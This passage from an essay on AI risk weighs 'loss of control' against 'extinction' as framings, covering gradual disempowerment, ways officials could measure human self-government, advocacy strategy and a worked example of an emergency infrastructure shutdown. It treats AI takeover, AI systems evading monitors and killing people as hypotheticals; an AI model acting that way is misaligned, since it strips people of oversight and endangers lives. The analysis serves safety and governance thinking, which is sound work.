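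Measuring severity by economic damage could hide an AI takeover, because the economy might grow faster than ever under AI rule, as it does for a while in the "race" ending of "AI 2027". An official using this measure would see nothing wrong until the AI started killing people. In a country that was gradually handing its government to AI, the official might report lower severity every year as the software improved.

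Stix and colleagues describe something close to gradual disempowerment, under another name. They expect economic and strategic pressure to push people into giving AI systems more resources and permissions. Society may then enter a "state of vulnerability", in which the systems have enough access to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. They recommend giving each system only the permissions its task requires, planning for emergencies, and monitoring AI closely for as long as the vulnerability lasts.

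In their account, this vulnerability matters because a disaster might follow. Someone who cares about self-government would say that part of the harm has happened once the vulnerability exists, even if the disaster never comes. Measuring that harm would mean finding out how long a tax office could keep working with its AI switched off, how often officials reject what the AI recommends and whether anything changes when they do, and whether a government elected on a promise to take decisions back from AI could keep it. None of these measures depends on how much damage AI has done, and officials could start collecting the data now.

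### Which threat to lead with

The argument for putting extinction first is that nothing else matters if it happens. Even an expert on gradual loss of power, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, makes this argument in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a response to a survey about the future of human resilience. He complains that the survey's questions assume people will still exist, and he thinks it may be more likely than not that humanity loses all its power and goes extinct, either quickly or gradually.

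Extinction is also easy to understand. People don't need a theory of political freedom to see why it would be bad, and nobody can reply that they might enjoy it, as some do when warned about a wise AI ruler. Coxon's post reached reporters who don't cover technology, including an arts reporter who asked Forlini, a friend, what to do about the coming AI apocalypse.

Forlini had no answer for her friend, which is the weakness of the approach. But a specific demand also has drawbacks. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi argues that the pause letter of March 2023 weakened the extinction statement that followed. For years afterwards, opponents used the letter to mock anyone who warned about advanced AI, as though all of them wanted an immediate pause. The extinction statement was a single sentence and gave opponents less to attack.

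A warning of extinction is easier to dispute than a warning of takeover, because it predicts that everyone will die. A critic can challenge it by describing how a few thousand people could plausibly survive. Listeners may then conclude that AI isn't dangerous, although an AI could rule the survivors.

The main advantage of leading with loss of control, rather than extinction, is that people can see control failing before it is too late. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, treats AI behaviour that undermines human control as an early warning and calls for clear red lines. A laboratory can test whether a model evades its monitors, and a government can send inspectors to check, but nobody can run a similar test for extinction. A warning about loss of control also covers most of the feared routes to extinction,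 since the AI usually has to take over first.

But "control" is a mild word, and a voter who hears that humans must stay in charge may not realise that billions of lives could depend on it. Almost everyone can also agree with the principle. When AI executives argued in November 2026 about handing power to superintelligence, they all claimed to support human control. Burnham's version has some content beyond the slogan because it includes outside checks, which a company could refuse.

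Human control of AI seems a better basis for laws and inspections than preventing extinction, though the risk of extinction is a reason to take them seriously. Christiano's two short sentences cover both control and extinction.

Treating the two threats as one creates problems that focusing on either alone does not. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* uses "extinction doctrine" for the view that superintelligence will escape control and lead to human extinction *or* permanent disempowerment. By this definition, someone who is sure that everyone will survive under AI rule believes in the extinction doctrine, and a critic who argues that some people would survive is not disagreeing with her.

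Confusing takeover with extinction could kill people in an emergency. Gruetzemacher's plan for the worst adversarial incidents includes shutting down power and other critical infrastructure, and accepting catastrophic collateral damage to prevent an "existential outcome". As an invented example, suppose a worldwide shutdown would certainly stop a takeover but would kill 500 million of the world's eight billion people. If the AI would otherwise kill everyone, the shutdown saves a net 7.5 billion lives. If it would kill half of humanity, the shutdown saves a net 3.5 billion. If it would rule without killing anyone, the shutdown kills 500 million people to keep the rest free. Counting only lives, the shutdown is worth it if the takeover would kill more than about 6% of humanity. The word "existential" covers all three cases, so whoever decides on the shutdown can't tell from it which case applies.
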